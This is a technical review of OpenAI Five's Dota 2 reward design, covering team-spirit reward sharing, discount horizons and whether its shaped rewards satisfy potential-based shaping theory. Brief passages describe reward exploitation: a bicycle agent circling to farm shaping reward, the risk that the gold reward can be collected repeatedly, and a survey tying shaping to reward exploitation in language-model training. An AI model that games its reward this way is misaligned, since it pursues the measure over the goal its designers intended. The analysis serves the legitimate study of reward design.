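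When researchers compared reward mixtures, fully shared reward often did worse than the alternatives. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) tested agents that split their reward between themselves, their team and the whole population. Agents specialized and divided labour when they kept some focus on themselves or their team, but did so poorly when they shared everything with the population. In a follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), agents earned the most with either a high weight on the team or a high weight on the whole population and a slight weight on themselves. In a simulation of air combat with two types of aircraft, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that individual reward did best in evaluation and shared reward worst. The two types earned about the same under individual reward,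 but under shared reward their earnings diverged and the weaker type learned less.

The number of agents also matters. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared shared reward with estimates of each language model's own contribution. In teams of three, where shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the individual signal, it found no benefit from the individual signal. In teams of nine, agents started as identical copies, and those trained on the individual signal beat those trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. A Dota 2 team, with five heroes, falls between these two sizes.

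Individual reward can also fail completely. In *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a small language model each receive one number, and the team succeeds if any of them submits the full sorted list. No agent can do this without messages from all the others. Agents trained on a shared team reward learned to coordinate, but agents rewarded only for their own success did not. This is a harder case for individual reward than the opening of a Dota 2 game, where a hero can practise last hits alone. Jha and colleagues also reduced the noise by comparing the results of eight separate teams on each problem, which OpenAI did not do. Shared reward may need fewer additional techniques than its critics expect. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites earlier results on StarCraft benchmarks in which agents using PPO, the learning algorithm behind OpenAI Five, matched more elaborate credit-assignment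 methods using only a team reward.

Le and Ta (2026) compared shared and individual reward in two versions of a foraging game in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*. Agents trained on shared reward learned to cooperate in both versions. Agents trained on individual reward could learn faster, but they risked settling on a poor strategy when the game required cooperation. Le and Ta's own method counts a teammate's reward only from the moment when an agent's action could have influenced it. In Dota 2, this would mean that a hero acting in the top lane gets no credit for a last hit in the bottom lane a second later, whereas OpenAI's formula gives that hero the same share as a teammate standing next to the creep. Le and Ta prove that their method needs less experience when agents rarely affect one another, and in their tests it matched or beat strong shared-reward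 and individual-reward methods.

OpenAI also used the same τ for all five heroes. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that when every agent in a group has the same mixture, some agents often neglect their own task to serve the shared reward. Groups with varied mixtures learned more general policies across several games. OpenAI's trial of random τ values varied the mixture from one game to the next, so it did not test different mixtures within a team.

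*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the procedure most similar to OpenAI's schedule. Agents first train only on their own rewards, then exchange a gradually increasing share until selfish behaviour turns into cooperation. The procedure is meant to measure how much of its own reward an agent can keep before cooperation breaks down, not to test whether a gradual increase produces stronger agents than a constant mixture.

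## Discount horizons: how far ahead OpenAI Five was trained to look

The reward list and team spirit determine how much reward a hero gets for an event, and the discount factor γ determines how much that reward counts towards the hero's earlier decisions. At the fifth minute of a game, for example, γ determines how much a victory forty minutes away counts relative to a creep that is about to die. OpenAI raised both γ and team spirit during training, and reported the value of γ in two different units.

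### Horizon and half-life

Berner and colleagues express γ as a length of game time, which they call the horizon:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

Here T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds for OpenAI Five. H is the discounted total of a reward of 1 per second that continues forever, T(1 + γ + γ² + …). Rewards beyond the horizon still count a little, since a reward H seconds away keeps about 37% of its weight and one 2H seconds away keeps about 14%.

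In its June 2018 post, OpenAI gave the half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its weight, rather than the horizon. For values of γ this close to 1, the half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon. A γ of 0.998 gives a half-life of 46 seconds and a horizon of 67 seconds. A γ of 0.9997 gives a half-life of about five minutes and a horizon of 444 seconds (7.4 minutes). The champion agent finished training with a half-life of 9.7 minutes and a horizon of 840 seconds (14 minutes), both slightly less than twice the values for a γ of 0.9997. Comparing its 14-minute horizon with the "five minutes" in the 2018 post would wrongly suggest an almost threefold increase.

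These horizons were long for the time. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was 0.5 seconds. OpenAI listed half-lives of 4.4 seconds for the Atari agent Rainbow and 46 seconds for another Atari agent. But a game of Dota 2 lasts 45 minutes, and in a forum comment on the announcement, the pseudonymous writer gwern called the horizons "absurdly short".

### What a distant victory is worth

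The table converts the four horizons that OpenAI used or planned. The last column shows when, in a 45-minute game, the reward for winning begins to outweigh the reward for a last hit made at that moment. It assumes the 2019 weights, 0.40 for a last hit at the start of the game, and heroes that keep their own rewards.

| Horizon | γ | Half-life | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | Weight of a reward 40 minutes away | Victory outweighs one last hit |
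|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.9978 | 42 s | 0.00005 | effectively 0 | in the last 5 minutes |
| 180 s | 0.9993 | 2.1 min | 0.04 | 0.000002 | in the last 13 minutes |
| 360 s | 0.9996 | 4.2 min | 0.19 | 0.001 | in the last 23 minutes |
| 840 s | 0.9998 | 9.7 min | 0.49 | 0.06 | in the last 40 minutes |

In a game that lasts well over forty minutes, the final result has almost no direct effect on what an agent with a 60-second horizon learns from the first forty. In that time, it learns about winning only through the rewards for gold, kills and towers. A better value function would not help, because the value function predicts the discounted return, and a victory forty minutes away adds almost nothing to that return.

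Even the longest horizon gives the result little weight in the opening. At minute five, a last hit on a creep is worth 0.31, while a victory at minute 45 is worth 0.007 with a horizon of 360 seconds and 0.32 with a horizon of 840 seconds. After ten months of lengthening the horizon, a hero that kept its own rewards would still value the victory at about one last hit. The champion agent's fully shared reward made the victory worth about five last hits.

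The shaped rewards worked because gold buys items, items help a team win fights, and winning fights lets it destroy towers and finally the ancient. Each step usually follows the previous one within a few minutes, so an agent can learn the sequence without any reward from the last step.

The weighting by game time works like a second discount on the shaped rewards. At a horizon of 840 seconds, a tower that falls ten minutes from now is worth 0.49 × 0.6, or 0.29, times as much as one that falls now. The reward for winning is exempt from the time weighting, so a win ten minutes from now is worth 0.49 times as much as a win now.

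Discounting also gives a winning team a reason to finish quickly and a losing team a reason to hold out. With the longest horizon, a ten-minute delay halves both the value of a victory and the penalty for a defeat, whereas for a human player a late win counts as much as an early one.

### The schedules and the cost of a long horizon

OpenAI Five's discount horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the run that produced the champion agent. In Rerun, the horizon started at 180 seconds. Starting on day 20, when Rerun's TrueSkill rating was 232, OpenAI gradually raised the horizon to 360 seconds over a day or two. OpenAI planned to raise it to 840 seconds but stopped the run first.

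If a long horizon brings the win into view, it might seem best to start with one. The trouble is noise. Suppose the rewards at each step vary randomly and independently with variance σ². The variance of the discounted return is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 H}{2T}$$

so it grows in proportion to the horizon. Going from 60 to 840 seconds multiplies it by 14, and an agent learning directly from returns would need about 14 times as much experience to detect the same small effect of a single action. Rewards in Dota 2 aren't independent, so the true factor will differ, but a longer horizon always attributes more unrelated events to each decision.

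OpenAI's training procedure used the value function to keep much of this noise away from the policy. It scored each action with generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the differences between what the value function predicted and what then happened. The weight of these prediction errors falls by about 5% per step, so errors in roughly the next 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds, count most. Later events affect the policy through the value function's estimates.

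The value function's estimates are poor at the start of training. OpenAI trained on segments of 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, and used the value estimate at the end of each segment in place of all later rewards. At the start of the segment, that estimate has a weight of 0.57 with a horizon of 60 seconds and 0.96 with a horizon of 840 seconds. With the longer horizon, an untrained value function's errors would pass back from segment to segment almost undiminished. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) describes the same concern in robotics. To keep early overestimates out of the training targets, its training starts with γ = 0, so the robot learns only from immediate rewards, and γ reaches its final value after 10,000 iterations.

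### The horizon experiment

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, resumed its training with several different horizons, and measured how often each version beat the starting agent. One version kept the 180-second horizon as a baseline. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest ones tried (between 6 and 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller as the horizon grew.

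Berner and colleagues concluded that their training could assign credit accurately over those time spans. The result supports the narrower claim that a skilled agent with a shaped reward gets better when later rewards count for more. It can't show that the agent learned from the distant victory, because a longer horizon also raises the weight of the next tower and the next kill. It also doesn't show what would happen in training from scratch, because they deliberately started with a trained agent, expecting long-term planning only in skilled play.

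Rerun overtook OpenAI Five although its horizon never went beyond 360 seconds. Berner and colleagues therefore list the step from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that were "ultimately not important". Yet they also believed that Rerun would have kept improving, partly because its horizon had not reached the final setting. Both views can be right if the longer horizon brings a modest gain, which would fit the diminishing returns in the experiment. No published run compares the two horizons at champion level with everything else equal.

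OpenAI trained one agent with a horizon longer than a typical game. In a small-scale experiment with winning and losing as the only rewards, it set the horizon to one hour, which gives a victory 45 minutes away a weight of 0.47. The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155. The comparison agent had shaped rewards and a horizon of 180 seconds, so the gap in skill between the two agents can't be attributed to shaping alone.

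Berner and colleagues observed that the agent rewarded only for winning or losing played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The thousands of decisions between an opening move and the result are a more likely cause than discounting alone, since the opening still had about half the weight of the final minutes.

### How far ahead the agent planned

A horizon describes how far ahead training counts rewards, and an agent with a 14-minute horizon may not plan 14 minutes ahead. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans inside the trained network. They attached small networks to its memory and trained them to predict events such as kills, the places a hero would reach and the buildings its team would destroy. If the agent's memory held information about a coming attack, these networks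 could learn to extract it.

Raiman and colleagues tested the predictors on 1,000 games of self-play and on the two games against OG. In the first OG game, the predictors indicated an attack on the middle-lane towers 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second, they indicated an attack on a tower in the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend it. The researchers concluded that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and found that the predictions reached further ahead as training went on.

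The agent may have looked further ahead than 90 seconds. The predictors had their own discount, with a two-minute horizon, so their output was weak for more distant events. They also may not have detected plans at all. Heroes walking towards a damaged tower make its fall likely, and a predictor could pick that up from the agent's record of their positions even if the agent had decided nothing.

The finding is still striking because training traced errors back through the network's memory over only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. To link an action to a tower that fell a minute later, training had to rely on the value function and on information the network carried forward in its memory.

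Raiman and colleagues explain the champion agent's high γ as a way to favour towers and winning over farming and kills. But γ discounts a tower and a creep equally if they come at the same time, so a high γ favours towers only because they take longer to earn. In 2018, OpenAI had made a related argument that its agents were optimizing over a long horizon because they gave up gold to group together and attack towers. But in the reward list, every hero receives 2.25 for an outer tower, and an attack can succeed in a minute or two, so an agent with a fairly short horizon could have learned the same behaviour.

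### AlphaStar's undiscounted result

Vinyals and colleagues left AlphaStar's match result undiscounted "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". With γ = 1, the result counts as much for a decision in the first minute as for one in the last. The value function predicts the result itself, and a win after five minutes is worth the same as a win after thirty.

The contrast with OpenAI Five is smaller than it looks, because AlphaStar's games lasted about ten minutes. OpenAI Five's final horizon was longer than that, and even at the first move a win would have kept about half its full weight.

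Unlike a long sum of shaped rewards, an undiscounted game result is a single number between −1 and +1, so its variance cannot exceed 1 however long the game lasts. But it is hard to detect the tiny effect that any one of thousands of actions has on that result. DeepMind's AlphaStar had an advantage here because it started from a network that was trained on human games and could already play a full match.

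During training, DeepMind also gave the value function the opponent's observations in addition to the agent's own. In a simplified test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose value function had only their own observations. Berner and colleagues called this approach a promising direction for Dota 2.

Another technique, the upgoing policy update, limits how far a later mistake can damage an earlier good move. It works backwards from the result:

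$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1} & \text{if the next action was at least as good as expected} \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the value function's estimate for the next situation. The update credits an action with what actually happened afterwards, up to the first poor action, and uses the estimate from there on. A strong opening can thus get credit even in a game that the agent later lost through poor play. In DeepMind's tests, adding this update raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%. DeepMind did not test a version of AlphaStar with a discounted result, so these tests can't show how much leaving out the discount contributed.

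### Other ways to lengthen the horizon

*How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had already tested raising γ during training on five Atari games, with five runs per game and condition. Compared with a fixed γ of 0.99, the average score rose from 7,960 to 13,031 in Q-bert, from 846 to 996 in Enduro and from 4,072 to 6,095 in Seaquest, and fell slightly in Breakout. In Seaquest, though, three of the five runs scored lower than any run with a fixed γ, while the other two scored above 11,000. A schedule that works on average can therefore be risky for a single run, and OpenAI Five was a single run that cost far more than an Atari agent. In longer runs on six games, the best scores in every game came from raising γ while lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. OpenAI also ended both of its runs with a higher horizon and a lower learning rate.

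The shape of the schedule matters because equal increases in γ do not lengthen the horizon equally. If γ rises linearly from 0.9978 to 0.9998, the horizon grows from 60 to 112 seconds in the first half of the schedule, and almost all of the increase to 840 seconds comes in the second half. Berner and colleagues describe their transitions as usually linear, over one to three days, but do not specify whether γ or the horizon changed linearly. *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings* (2024), a paper on training networks to predict physical systems, reports that accuracy dropped temporarily as a linearly increasing discount factor approached 1, and that an S-shaped schedule lengthened the prediction horizon more gradually.

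Some researchers tie the horizon to the amount of data instead. *POMRL* (2022) adapts a rule in which γ equals 1 − 1/N^(1/5), where N grows with the experience gathered so far. The horizon, measured in steps, is then the fifth root of N. Doubling it takes 32 times as much data, and OpenAI's fourteenfold increase would take more than 500,000 times as much. OpenAI lengthened its horizon far faster by having engineers change settings when they saw progress level off.

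*AdaGamma* (2026) uses a network to learn a separate discount for each situation after a warm-up period. Its PPO tests compare the learned discounts with a fixed γ of 0.99 on simulated robots, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, while OpenAI Five's final horizon was 6,300 steps. The tests therefore don't show whether a learned discount would work over a game as long as Dota 2.

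Designers can also fade out the shaped rewards and leave γ unchanged. *PhysEDA* (2026), on computer-chip layout, multiplies its shaping reward by a weight that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over 200 rounds of training, so that the agent eventually learns only from the real objective. In a shorter stage of 100 rounds, that schedule did no better than a small constant weight. OpenAI made winning count for more by lengthening the horizon and sharing the reward more widely, but it kept rewarding gold and last hits until the end of training.

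## Whether OpenAI Five's shaping changed which play was best

An agent that is rewarded for gold and last hits until the end of its training might learn to pursue them rather than the win. A 1999 theorem identifies the kind of extra reward that can never have this effect, so each entry on OpenAI's list can be checked against it.

### Extra reward that cannot change the best play

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that designers can safely add reward if they derive it from a score attached to each state of the game. Let Φ(s) be the score of state s, also called its potential. Designers can choose any scores they like. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives

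$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of its ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor the agent trains with. Whichever policy was best without this extra reward is still best with it.

The proof adds up the extra reward over a game of T steps. Every score between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, once with a plus sign when the agent reaches the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel:

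$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the score of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends only on where the game started, so all ways of playing lose the same amount of reward and their ranking doesn't change.

According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a quick check when there is no discounting is whether the extra reward sums to zero around every loop that returns to its starting state. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that were not based on potentials.

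### Several learners in one game

The 1999 theorem covers a single agent, while a game of Dota 2 has ten heroes whose policies keep changing. With several learners, a Nash equilibrium usually replaces the best policy. This is a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) showed that the same cancellation works for each player separately, so potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) added that each player can have its own scores.

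But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one, in which both agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned the best outcome in 72% of runs. They learned it in every run when shaping favoured matching actions, and in none when it favoured mismatched ones. In those runs they learned the safe option instead, which is worse but still an equilibrium of the original game.

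Another group received fixed bonuses that were not based on potentials, 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching. These agents earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 for a mismatch and 20 for a match, so they learned to mismatch, which was not an equilibrium of the original game.

### OpenAI's rewards, entry by entry

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward "loosely after potential-based shaping functions" and added, without explaining why, that "the guarantees therein do not apply here". The table shows the result of the loop check for each entry, ignoring the discount factor for now.

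| Reward | Is it the change in a score of the game state? | What a repeated cycle pays |
|---|---|---|
| Health and mana | Yes | Nothing, because recovery cancels the loss |
| Towers, barracks, shrines, the ancient's health | Yes | No cycle, because destroyed buildings stay destroyed |
| Experience | Yes | No cycle, because heroes never lose experience |
| Gold gained | No | +0.6 for every 100 gold earned and used up |
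| Gold spent without the courier | No | +0.06 for every 100 gold |
| Last hits and denies | No | The same amount for every creep |
| Killing a hero, dying, losing a courier | No | The same amount every time |
| Gaining the Aegis | No | +5 for each one, and no deduction when it is used |
| Being in the wrong lane | No | −0.15 for every second |

The gold reward is the most important failure. A hero who earns 100 gold, buys healing items and uses them up has the same gold and items as before, but has collected 0.6 in reward. It can repeat this for the whole game. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewarding changes in net worth, the hero's gold plus the value of its items. Buying a sword would then earn no reward, and using up a healing item or losing gold on death would earn a negative one.

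The health reward passes the test for leaving the best play unchanged only if a hero who returns to life regains the 2 points it lost by dying. OpenAI's 2018 version computed each reward as the increase in a score from one step to the next, which suggests that the hero did regain them.

The lane penalty is less harmful than it looks in the table because it depended on lane assignments that the network received as input. In real matches every lane was open, so the best policy did not have to account for the penalty.

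Subtracting the enemy team's average reward does not cause a failure either. If every hero's reward is the change in a score, then one hero's reward minus the five enemy heroes' average is also the change in a score.

### The missing discount factor

Even health and buildings do not have exactly the form that the theorem requires. OpenAI paid the plain change in the score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without multiplying the new score by γ. The difference is easy to isolate:

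$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in square brackets does not change which play is best. The rest is a hidden bonus, added at every step, for being in a state with a high score. Since the horizon H equals T / (1 − γ), where T here is the number of seconds per step, the bonus is Φ/H per second. A hero at full health has a health score of 2. With the 60-second horizon that OpenAI used at the start, it receives 2 points per minute for staying healthy, as much as for five last hits at 0.40 each. With the final horizon of 840 seconds, it receives 0.14 per minute.

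A longer horizon does not remove the problem, however, because the agent also counts the bonus for longer. If a hero keeps its score permanently, the discounted total of the bonus is Φ at any horizon.

OpenAI's plain difference rewards an agent for taking buildings early. The later a tower falls, the less it is worth, whether or not attacking early improves the chance of winning. Under the safe formula, an agent gains nothing from shaping by taking a tower now rather than later.

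*SAT-MARL*, a 2020 paper on training several agents to follow specifications, has the same mismatch, with γ = 1 in the shaping reward and 0.95 in most of the training. Based on one of its test scenarios, the paper judges the practical effect negligible. It also notes that, in any case, no proof guarantees that its learning algorithm finds the best policy with deep neural networks. The same caveat applies to OpenAI Five, whose network had 159 million parameters, because the theorem is about the best possible policy and nothing guarantees that training finds it.

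### Reward that the team never pays back

The proof requires the final state to have a score of zero, so an agent must lose its whole score when the game ends. Otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total, and the agent has a reason to finish with a high score.

OpenAI Five's heroes kept their shaping rewards when the game ended. Suppose a team could destroy the ancient at minute 30 but first spends two minutes on the three towers in another lane. Those towers give each hero a reward of 9.75, or about 1.9 after weighting by game time and discounting at the final horizon. The delay lowers the value of the victory by about 0.9. If the win is equally certain either way, the reward favours taking the towers first. Under potential-based shaping, the towers would add nothing, and the team would do best to finish the game.

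Designers could treat the total gold a hero has ever earned as part of the game state. The reward for gold would then also be the change in a score, and no cycle could return to an earlier state because the total only rises. To meet the same requirement and keep the guarantee, designers would have to subtract all of that reward at the end of the game, so that a win with 10,000 gold was worth as much as a win with 20,000.

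### Game-time weighting and team spirit

OpenAI multiplied its rewards by a factor that falls by 40% every ten minutes, so a loss and a later gain that reverses it don't fully cancel. A hero that drops from full to half health at minute 10 loses 0.34 in reward, but gets back only 0.30 if it heals fully two minutes later.

Designers can let rewards shrink over time without giving up the guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the scores themselves may change during training, as long as the extra reward uses each state's score at the moment the agent was there:

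$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached the two states. The terms cancel as before. To do this, OpenAI would have had to shrink the scores rather than the rewards, so a hero at full health would have lost a little reward as its health score shrank.

Changing team spirit (τ) is a smaller problem. Lu and colleagues showed that teammates can have different health scores without disturbing the equilibria, and a weighted average of five scores is still a score. Rewards that pass the check therefore still pass it when shared at any constant τ. Raising τ during training would break the cancellation only slightly. In Rerun, τ rose from 0.3 to 0.8 over a day or two, and a training game took at most about two hours, so τ could have changed by no more than about 0.04 within one game.

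τ matters much more for the rewards that fail the check, but even full sharing does not fix them. With full sharing, teammates no longer compete for last hits, but the team still earns reward for gold whether or not that gold leads to a win.

*MARS-RA* (2026) uses another method to divide credit within a team. It estimates each agent's contribution, turns the estimates into scores, and rewards only the changes in those scores. Because the estimates change during training, it relies on Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result.

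### What the failed check means for OpenAI Five

At minute 10, each unit of gold is worth 0.0036. With the final horizon and a shared reward, a victory at minute 45 is worth 0.45 to each hero as valued at minute 10, and a defeat is worth −0.45 because enemy rewards are subtracted. The difference between winning and losing is 0.9, which equals a lead of 250 gold per hero. This counts only the ancient and the win, and a losing team would also lose reward as its towers fell. Still, a team that only maximized its reward from minute 10 onwards would accept a somewhat lower chance of winning in exchange for a modest amount of gold.

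In most situations, collecting shaped reward also helps the team win, since gold makes a later win more likely. The two goals conflict when, for example, heroes would earn more reward by killing creeps than by defending a tower, but defending would give the team a better chance of winning.

*ARMS* (2026) proves that, in games without chance, two reward functions have the same Nash equilibria if they rank all possible courses of play in the same order. This condition is less demanding than the 1999 theorem's, but OpenAI's reward still fails it, because a team can earn more reward from a long loss in which it collects a lot of gold than from a quick win in which it collects little. The proof also doesn't cover Dota 2, because the game involves chance.

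Failing the check does not prove that the best play changed in Dota 2. Lu and colleagues proved that other kinds of extra reward change the equilibria in some game, not in every game. The calculations above make a change likely but cannot show how large it was.

They also do not show that the trained agent played worse than it would have with a safe shaping reward or with no shaping. An agent can be far from the best play under either reward, and then how quickly it improves is what matters. OpenAI's small-scale agent trained without shaped rewards had the right goal from the first game but learned much more slowly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) states that agents often need frequent rewards to discover a distant objective within a practical training budget. Its own experiments use only potential-based shaping, so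 that the extra reward does not itself pull the agent away from the designers' goal.

### When shaping speeds up learning

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that it helps learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the partial explanations of why shaping helps. One of them, from Laud and DeJong in 2003, relies on the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and the first reward that gives useful information about it. (This differs from the discount horizon H.) When the reward horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the problem rather than on the whole problem. In Dota 2, the result can come 20,000 decisions after an opening move, but the reward for a last hit comes within a second or so. By this theory, OpenAI's list of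 rewards helped learning, whether or not it left the best play unchanged.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) covers the ideal case, in which each state's score is the return that the best policy would collect from there. The reward for a single step is then exactly how much worse an action is than the best one available, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. Knowing those scores would require having already solved the game, but OpenAI's weights for gold, towers and health can be read as the designers' rough guess at them. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the theorem does not specify which scores to choose.

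According to the Brown University slides, a bad guess in a potential-based reward can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. OpenAI's gold reward did not have that protection, so a weight that was much too high could have changed the agent's goal as well as its speed of learning.

### When shaping misleads

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, separates bonuses by whether the agent can collect them repeatedly. According to the study, a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot pile up, though it can still change which course of play an agent prefers. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can make longer games more attractive. OpenAI's tower rewards are the milestone type, while its creep rewards are closer to the repeated type because new creeps keep coming for as long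 as the game lasts.

This could have given a winning team a reason to prolong the game. At minute 30, with the final horizon, waiting one more minute lowers the value of a victory by about 0.47 per hero. A last hit is worth 0.086 at that point, so each hero would need about five and a half more last hits per minute than its opponents to make up for the delay. OpenAI gave 101 as the most last hits one hero could get in a lane in ten minutes, so three lanes supply about 30 a minute, or six for each hero on a team. A team would have to last-hit nearly every lane creep while its opponents got almost none. The discount and the weighting by game time therefore removed most of the incentive to stall, at least for lane creeps. At shorter horizons, a delay lowers the value of a victory even more.

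Shaping rewards can also mislead agents during training even when they leave the best policy unchanged. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a bonus for varied answers when training language models to reason. The paper shows that the bonus doesn't change the best policy, but still warns of trouble during training, because on hard problems a model can earn the bonus much more easily than it can find a correct answer. The method therefore gives the bonus only for correct answers. The equivalent in Dota 2 would be to reward last hits only in games the team goes on to win, which would bring back the long delay before reward that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

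In theory, adding the same constant to every score should not change which policy is best, but it can affect learning. The 2026 review of dynamic shaping cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which such a shift measurably improved learning with deep networks.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) links reward shaping to reward exploitation, since each component designers add is another the agent can exploit. Sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they leave the agent fewer options.

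## How the shaped reward affected OpenAI Five's play

OpenAI twice trained a Dota 2 agent with a reward based only on whether it won or lost, first in one-on-one games and later in full five-on-five games. No other published experiment removed all of the shaped rewards, so these two runs are the best evidence of what those rewards did.

### Training on wins and losses alone

In August 2017, OpenAI presented a bot for one-on-one Dota 2, in which each side has a single hero. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2017) assumed that the bot had a shaped reward. Irpan thought that learning from the game's result alone would be "insane", though just about possible.

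OpenAI Five's shaped reward covered last hits, kills and similar events. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that it had also trained an agent without these rewards. That agent learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off for a while in the middle of training, whereas OpenAI's agents usually improve smoothly. It reached a TrueSkill of 70, about semi-professional level, while OpenAI's best one-on-one bot reached 90.

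The reward may not account for all of that gap, because OpenAI had also coached the bot it took to a tournament in 2017. For example, after a professional beat the bot with an unusual choice of items, the team added those items to the ones the bot practised with. If this was the bot rated 90, some of the 20 points came from coaching.

In five-on-five games, the agent without shaped rewards reached a TrueSkill of 155, on a scale where a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. It was far better than OpenAI's hand-written program (105) but far worse than the agent that beat OG (254). Agents that Berner and colleagues trained at small scale with the shaped reward passed 175 in about a week. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since four identical runs differed by only about 2 points. However, the agent without shaped rewards also had a longer discount horizon, which could account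 for part of the gap.

Berner and colleagues write that the extra rewards were "important for successful training" and refer to the appendix with this experiment. The experiment supports the narrower claim that shaped rewards made training much faster, though the agent could learn without them.

That speed mattered because training took so much computation. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). If the tenfold slowdown from the one-on-one game also applied to five heroes, Rerun would have needed about 1,500 without shaped rewards, twice as much as OpenAI Five used in ten months. The real slowdown could be worse, since credit must be divided among more heroes in a five-on-five game. The agent might also have stopped improving well below champion level, but OpenAI never published a run long enough to find out.

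An accidental experiment suggests that extra training can replace at least some individual rewards. OpenAI used a special reward to teach its one-on-one bot "creep blocking", which means walking in front of your own creeps to slow them down so that the first fight takes place closer to your own tower. Later, a team member left a two-on-two agent training while he was on holiday, and it learned to creep block without any reward for it.

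The five-on-five experiment also gives the only direct evidence of how the reward affected style. The agent without shaped rewards was weak in the opening but could coordinate late fights. OpenAI Five had roughly the opposite problem in August 2018, when it lost two games against top players. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

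OpenAI's weighting of rewards by game time could have contributed to this because it made late rewards small, but the two agents also differed in skill, horizon and opponents. OpenAI blamed insufficient training, bugs and the remaining hand-written parts of the system.

### How the style changed

Berner and colleagues warn that OpenAI Five's style is hard to analyse rigorously and was "likely influenced by our shaped reward function". They describe the style by summarising comments from human players, and did not measure any of its traits or compare styles under different shaped rewards.

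According to this summary, the agent at first preferred large group fights to collecting resources. If it gained an early advantage, it could win in under 20 minutes. If the opponents avoided early fights, it fell behind and could not recover, so its losses often took over 45 minutes. Later versions still relied on group fights, but when they were behind they avoided fighting and collected gold. They also concentrated gold on their strongest heroes, as human teams do.

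The lengths of OpenAI Five's matches against human teams fit this description:

| Period | Wins | Length of wins | Losses | Length of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 4 | 15 to 32 min | 0 | |
| August 2018 | 3 | 17 to 25 min | 5 | 36 to 52 min |
| October 2018 | 3 | 32 to 49 min | 0 | |
| January and February 2019 | 7 | 17 to 32 min | 0 | |
| April 2019 (OG) | 2 | 21 and 38 min | 0 | |

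In August 2018, all of OpenAI Five's losses lasted longer than any of its wins. By October, it could also win long games, and it beat Team Lithium twice in matches of more than 48 minutes. The opponents differed, though, and the three August wins were shorter partly because the human teams surrendered. Some of the recorded lengths may be wrong, since Berner and colleagues list 31:33 for three matches and 20:51 for two.

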